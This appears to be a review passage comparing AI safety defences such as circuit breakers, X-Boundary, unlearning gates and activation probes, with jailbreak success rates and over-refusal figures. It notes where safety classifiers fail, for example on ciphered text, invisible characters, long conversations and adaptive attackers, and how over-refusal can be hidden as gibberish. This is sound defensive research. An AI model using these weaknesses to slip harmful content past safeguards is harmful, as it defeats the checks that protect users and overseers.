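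*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies harmless questions about sensitive topics, such as what methamphetamine does to the body, and calls them "boundary-safe". In plots of activations after several kinds of safety training, including circuit breaking, some boundary-safe questions were mixed in with harmful ones. The paper argues that the rerouting loss does not specify where the boundary between harmful and harmless should be. The model learns a boundary as a by-product, and rerouting then disturbs any harmless activation that falls on the wrong side.

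Their remedy keeps the rerouting and retain losses and adds a third:

separation loss = ReLU( cosine similarity of h(refusal) and h₀(boundary-safe) )

Here h(refusal) is the trained model's activation on a refusal to a harmful request, and h₀(boundary-safe) is the frozen model's activation on a harmless borderline question with its answer. The loss is 0 once the two are at right angles. It pushes refusals away from borderline questions to isolate harmful text. Lu and colleagues reason that this works because the retain set contains refusals, so training moves most harmful activations toward refusal, and whatever is far from refusals will also be far from harmful text.

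That step is doubtful for circuit breakers as Zou and colleagues built them. The rerouting loss doesn't specify where harmful activations should go. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that the method tends to produce gibberish, which they consider a serious drawback where users need a clear refusal. If harmful activations end up somewhere other than refusal, the separation loss would still make the model less likely to refuse borderline questions, but it would do less to keep the activations on those questions from being corrupted.

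Lu and colleagues trained and tested versions of three models. They measured over-refusal on four collections of benign prompts (XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest) and security with three multi-turn attacks. The table averages the results for each model. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model and measure | Original | Refusal fine-tuning | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
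| Llama-3-8B, benign prompts refused | 9.4 | 37.2 | 34.8 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, attacks that succeeded | 39.2 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, benign prompts refused | 8.2 | 46.7 | 31.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attacks that succeeded | 59.2 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B, benign prompts refused | 12.1 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 19.8 |
| Mistral-7B, attacks that succeeded | 53.2 | 25.8 | 12.8 | 14.5 |

Circuit breakers made Llama-3-8B refuse more than a third of these prompts, nearly four times as many as before. The model's MMLU score, a measure of general ability, didn't reveal this problem, since it fell only from 68.3% to 67.7%. X-Boundary removed most of the extra refusals and reduced protection by at most about three points. On PHTest, the hardest of the four collections for Llama-3-8B, the model refused 13.7% of prompts originally, 52.0% with circuit breakers and 28.7% with X-Boundary.

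Lu and colleagues trained these circuit breakers with added multi-turn harmful conversations, unlike the version Zou and colleagues released. This probably helps explain why Crescendo succeeded only 10% of the time on Llama-3-8B, against 54.2% in the automated tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Training on conversations that begin innocently may also cause more false alarms on harmless text, so the released version could have fewer.

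X-Boundary also combines a new separation loss with a retain set that includes borderline questions and helpful answers to them. Those examples would protect borderline questions even without the new loss, much as adding virology text to RMU's retain set stops RMU from corrupting activations on harmless virology questions. The improvement over circuit breakers therefore shows the effect of the separation loss only if both models had the same retain set.

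### Whether gibberish counts as a refusal

The same results also contain evidence in favour of circuit breakers. On three of the four collections, all three models refused fewer benign prompts with circuit breakers than after supervised refusal fine-tuning. On OKTest, for example, Qwen2.5-7B refused 26.0% with circuit breakers and 57.7% after refusal fine-tuning. OR-Bench was the exception. Circuit breakers did worse there on every model, and Mistral-7B refused 55.0% with them and 29.3% after refusal fine-tuning. A defence that acts on harmful processing could well refuse fewer harmless prompts than one that trains the model to refuse.

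But the comparison depends on how an evaluator counts corrupted replies. When refusal fine-tuning causes a false alarm, the model declines in a recognisable sentence, whereas a model with a circuit breaker can answer a harmless question with nonsense. A script that searches for phrases like "I can't help" would count the refusal but miss the nonsense, and a judge asked only whether the model refused might miss it too. Lu and colleagues define over-refusal as the share of benign prompts that a model "incorrectly refuses to answer", which could be read as including or excluding gibberish.

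The over-refusal rate can depend heavily on how it is measured. Suppose a circuit breaker disrupts 30 of 100 benign prompts, and the model refuses in 10 cases and produces gibberish in 20. Searching for refusal phrases would give an over-refusal rate of 10%, while checking whether the user got an answer would give 30%. A refusal-trained model that declined 25 of the prompts would score much worse than the circuit breaker on the first measure and slightly better on the second. A low refusal rate is weak evidence that a circuit breaker leaves harmless requests alone, unless someone has also checked that the replies are coherent and answer the question.

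## How the trained-in defence compares with a separate detector

If circuit breakers work by detecting harmful text and then corrupting the activations, a different response to detection should be able to replace the corruption. A developer could leave the model unchanged, train a probe on its activations and end the reply when the probe detects harmful text. If this protects the model about as well as representation rerouting (RR), detection is enough to explain most of the protection. If RR does something more, it should protect the model clearly better than the probe does, at least against attacks that a detector misses.

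### Probes trained on the same data

In 2024, Zou and colleagues compared RR with a separate detector, which they called harmfulness probing. They trained two probes on the same data as RR. The linear probe compares a weighted sum of an activation's entries with a threshold. The other probe is a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Both read the activations of every token in the reply, at layer 16 in Mistral-7B and at the last layer in Llama-3-8B. As soon as a probe flagged a token, the system stopped the model and replaced the reply with a refusal message.

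A detector that flags everything would stop every attack, so the researchers chose thresholds that gave the probes about the same false-alarm rate as RR on ordinary requests from WildChat. On Mistral, the rate was 3.6% for both probes and 3.4% for RR. On Llama-3, it was 6.2% for all three. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The averages cover five tests, two of which appear in the other rows.

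| Model and test | Refusal training only | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, average | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7B, plain requests | 57.8 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B, optimised numerical input | 92.1 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, average | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, plain requests | 12.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, optimised numerical input | 80.4 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |

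The neural-network probe achieved 96% of RR's reduction in average attack success on Mistral and 87% on Llama-3. On Mistral, the probe did better than RR against optimised numerical inputs and hand-written jailbreaks. But on Llama-3, RR did better in all five tests and let through fewer than half as many attacks.

RR had its largest relative lead on plain requests, possibly because the probes read only the reply, while RR can also react to an openly harmful request. RR also trains weights in 21 layers and may learn to separate harmful text more sharply than a probe, which can use only what the original model computes at one layer.

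The comparison favours the probes in two ways. As Zou and colleagues point out, the attackers didn't know about the probe and didn't optimise against it. The attacks that use the model's gradients to search for an input would probably have succeeded more often if they had also tried to keep the probe's score low. The system also replaced the whole reply after an alarm, so the judge never saw the text written before the alarm. A chatbot that displays words as it generates them would already have shown that text to the user.

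The results are what we would expect if RR detects harmful content and then corrupts the activations, but we can't tell from them how RR works inside the model. A probe could match RR on these tests even if RR had erased the harmful ability, because both would prevent the harmful reply. The tests do show that a developer can get most of the protection without erasing anything.

### Building the gate openly

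Some unlearning methods, such as gradient difference and NPO, don't train the activations toward a target. They only make particular answers less likely, which looks more like forgetting than what RMU does. In *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether these two methods also depend on detection. They taught models about some of the invented authors in the TOFU dataset, used the methods to unlearn part of that material, and kept a third group of authors that the models never saw.

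A model that had forgotten an author should treat that author like one it had never encountered. Before unlearning, the activations for all three groups overlapped. Afterwards, the activations for the unlearned authors were far from those for the other two groups, so unlearning had made those authors easier to pick out. Across two models and two methods, scores on the unlearned material tended to be lower when the separation was stronger. When the researchers added a question about an unlearned author to an ordinary question, the model also answered the ordinary question worse.

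Their own method, Gated Representation Unlearning (GRUN), builds the detector as a separate part. It freezes the model's weights and changes the activation h of the prompt's last token:

h′ = h + g(h) · φ(h)

φ(h) = Rᵀ(W·h + b − R·h)

The gate g is a small classifier with an output between 0 and 1. R picks out four directions in the activation, and φ moves the activation along them toward learned values. The formula matches the gate formula for RMU, except that a learned change replaces the fixed vector. GRUN applies it at three of the later layers. Unlike the losses for RMU and RR, GRUN's loss includes a term that trains the gate to output 1 on text to be unlearned and 0 on text to be kept. When Ren and colleagues left out this term, the gate still improved unlearning, but by less. The unlearning loss alone therefore pushed the gate toward separating the two kinds of text.

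They also trained GRUN with the RMU loss and tested it on WMDP, adjusting its strength so that MMLU scores stayed close to those of ordinary RMU. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original | 69.6 | 41.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1, RMU | 49.4 | 33.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1, GRUN | 37.2 | 29.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 66.8 | 43.7 | 58.1 |
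| Mistral-7B, RMU | 25.6 | 25.2 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GRUN | 29.3 | 27.8 | 53.5 |

GRUN suppressed more than RMU on Llama 3.1 and slightly less on Mistral. GRUN leaves the original weights unchanged, so deleting the added module, which is less than 0.05% of the model's size, restores the original model. The WMDP biology score can therefore fall from 69.6% to 37.2% without any loss of knowledge. This doesn't prove that RMU also leaves the knowledge in place, but it makes a low WMDP score very weak evidence that knowledge was removed.

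GRUN makes its decision at the end of the prompt, so it can't respond to a reply that becomes harmful later. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions about unlearned authors to get past the gate, and the gate still worked. But the reworded questions probably still referred to the same people and books, so this is an easier test than a disguised hazardous request.

*HiddenGuard* makes its decisions token by token. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HiddenGuard*, trained two components that run alongside an unchanged model. The first, called the activator, computes a signal s for the text as a whole, using losses modelled on those of RR. The second, called the router, is a small transformer that gives each token a score r based on the activations of the token and its neighbours. The system hides a token only if both values exceed their thresholds:

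s > τₐ and r > τᵣ

The user then sees a redaction mark in place of the token, but the model continues from the original token, so its later sentences stay coherent. A reply about a medicine could keep its general explanation and lose only a dangerous detail, whereas corruption in an RMU model tends to ruin everything after the trigger.

The activator classified more than 99.9% of texts correctly, but the router was less accurate on single tokens. On Llama-3-8B, under the stricter of two scoring rules, 85% of the tokens it hid were harmful, and it hid 87% of the harmful tokens. A reader might guess some hidden words from the surrounding text, and the 13% of harmful tokens that the router missed could include the important one. Depending on the attack, the success rate on Llama-3-8B was 11.6% to 40.0% without the defence and 0.9% to 6.8% with it. Mei and colleagues took their attacks from the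 same benchmark as Zou and colleagues but ran their own selection, so small differences from RR's results are weak evidence about which defence is better.

### What changes when the detector is separate

A separate detector produces a score, and the company that runs the model decides what to do with it. It can end the reply with a clear refusal, send the conversation to a slower and more accurate checker, or record high scores and look for accounts that keep producing them. A circuit breaker can only make the model produce gibberish. Someone whose harmless question triggers it gets no explanation, and the company may not know that anything happened.

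A company can recover some of this information by reading a circuit breaker's activations, as Zou and colleagues suggested. Comparing them with the original model's activations would mean running two models for every conversation. A probe trained to distinguish corrupted activations from normal ones would need almost no extra compute, and the task should be easy because the corruption is so large. For RMU, a dot product with the target direction u may be enough, because a token's component along u should be close to the large constant c when the gate is open and close to 0 when it is closed. Neither method would flag harmful content before the corruption starts, but the company could replace the gibberish with a proper message and keep a log.

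The sensitivity of a circuit breaker depends on the training data, the weights on the two losses and the number of training steps. If it interrupts too many nurses with legitimate questions, the developer has to retrain the model, then test its resistance to attacks and its general ability again. With a probe, the developer can just change the detection threshold. The threshold can differ between biology and fraud, or between a hospital and an anonymous user, and a company can lower it on the day someone discovers a new attack.

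A detector that only reads activations also leaves every reply unchanged until it raises an alarm, whereas RR slightly changes the activations even on harmless text. But a separate detector is an extra component to run, and anyone who hosts a downloaded model can leave it out. A developer who controls the servers can use both, and Zou and colleagues suggest combining them as layers of defence.

### Harm that the model doesn't represent

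Any detector that works on activations can fail because the activations contain no sign that the text is harmful, or because the detector doesn't act on the sign they contain. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to separate these failures in content guards, models that label prompts as safe or unsafe. They tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, each in plain text and under 19 kinds of disguise. They trained a linear probe on a guard's activations for the plain prompts and applied it unchanged to the disguised ones. If the probe detected harm in a prompt that the guard had labelled safe, the guard had represented the harm without acting on it.

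The first analysis suggested that the probe often found harmful content that Llama Guard missed. For one simple cipher, the probe seemed to detect 77% of harmful prompts, and Llama Guard blocked none of them. But Llama Guard's base model couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe must have responded to something other than the harmful content. For example, the harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and a disguise preserves that difference. The probe also did better on disguised versions of prompts from its own training set than on other disguised prompts.

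After Zhang and colleagues controlled for these effects, the number of disguises for which they trusted the probe fell from 17 to 3 for Llama Guard and from 12 to 4 for WildGuard. The clearest remaining case was text interspersed with invisible characters, where Llama Guard represented but didn't block about 8 harmful prompts in 100 and WildGuard about 7. They treat whether the guards represent the harm in real ciphers as unmeasured, because a linear probe can miss information that the activations hold in another form. They also didn't test whether the guards' verdicts use the information the probe found.

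A defence can miss harmful text because it fails to use information in the activations, or because the activations lack that information. A better decision rule or more safety training can help with the first problem, but neither will help with the second until the model can read the text. Circuit breakers and RMU seem to have both problems. When Bullwinkel and colleagues placed the same harmful reply after a long conversation, its activations looked less harmful, so a probe on those activations would probably have missed it too. RMU's weakness to words split in unusual ways may be different, because the model may recognise those words only above the layers that RMU edits. A separate detector on later layers might catch harmful text that RMU misses.

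### Detectors in deployed systems

The largest developers have published accounts of systems that detect harm without corrupting the model's activations. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check the user's prompt and the reply. Anthropic chose the less accurate of two designs for the reply checker because it made it simpler to show users the reply while the model was writing it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and refused 0.38% more harmless queries.

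Probes need far less computation because the model has already computed the activations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a detector that added only one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25%. It warned that attackers hadn't yet had a chance to adapt to the lower-compute detector.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that followed, which targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer of the model and scores each token as it appears. To keep one odd token from stopping a harmless reply, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. They also had to deal with the harmless openings of harmful replies. Their labels cover whole conversations, so an ordinary loss would teach the probe to be suspicious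 of an opening that harmful and harmless replies share. They weighted each token's loss by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

where zₜ is the averaged score at token t. If a harmful reply has scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last token gets about 99.8% of the weight, and the probe pays almost nothing for treating the first two as harmless. In a harmless reply, the same rule puts the weight on whichever token looks most dangerous, so it penalises false alarms heavily. The RMU and RR losses have no such weighting.

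The probe doesn't stop a reply by itself. It sends suspicious conversations to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the prompt and reply together. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe nearly matched the classifier at catching recorded jailbreaks but flagged more harmless scientific requests, an error RMU also makes. An RMU model corrupts its answer after such an error, while this system only sends the request for a second check. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology, and one that takes more compute examines those that are. A topic detector is a reasonable first step if it only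 selects conversations for further checking.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the new system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real traffic without blocking anyone. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation. RR's false-alarm rate of 6.2% on Llama-3 is far higher, but RR was meant to cover every sort of harm, and a system that covers only a few weapons subjects has much less to flag.

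Paid testers then spent about 1,700 hours attacking the complete system. In 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, an attack that drew detailed answers to most of eight test questions. They found no universal jailbreak, which would have drawn answers to all eight. This partly addresses the caveat about attackers who don't know of the probe, since these testers had to get past the whole system. The rate of 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts is the lowest of any version, but it rests on a single case. The previous version, which had no probe, had a rate of 0.0088. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one serious weakness or none about 48% of the time. Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

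Google's researchers are less optimistic about probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only the user's input. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Cybersecurity is a hard case because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things, so the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary requests the heaviest penalty when choosing thresholds. They also combined the probe with a full language model. The combined system uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to the language model. With the language model handling 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the uncertainty was large.

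Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. One common design averages evidence over the whole text, which can dilute a harmful passage in a long document. The researchers had more success with designs that use the strongest evidence found anywhere in the text. Long conversations and jailbreaks remained difficult, as they do for RR. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output far more easily than its internal activations. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.
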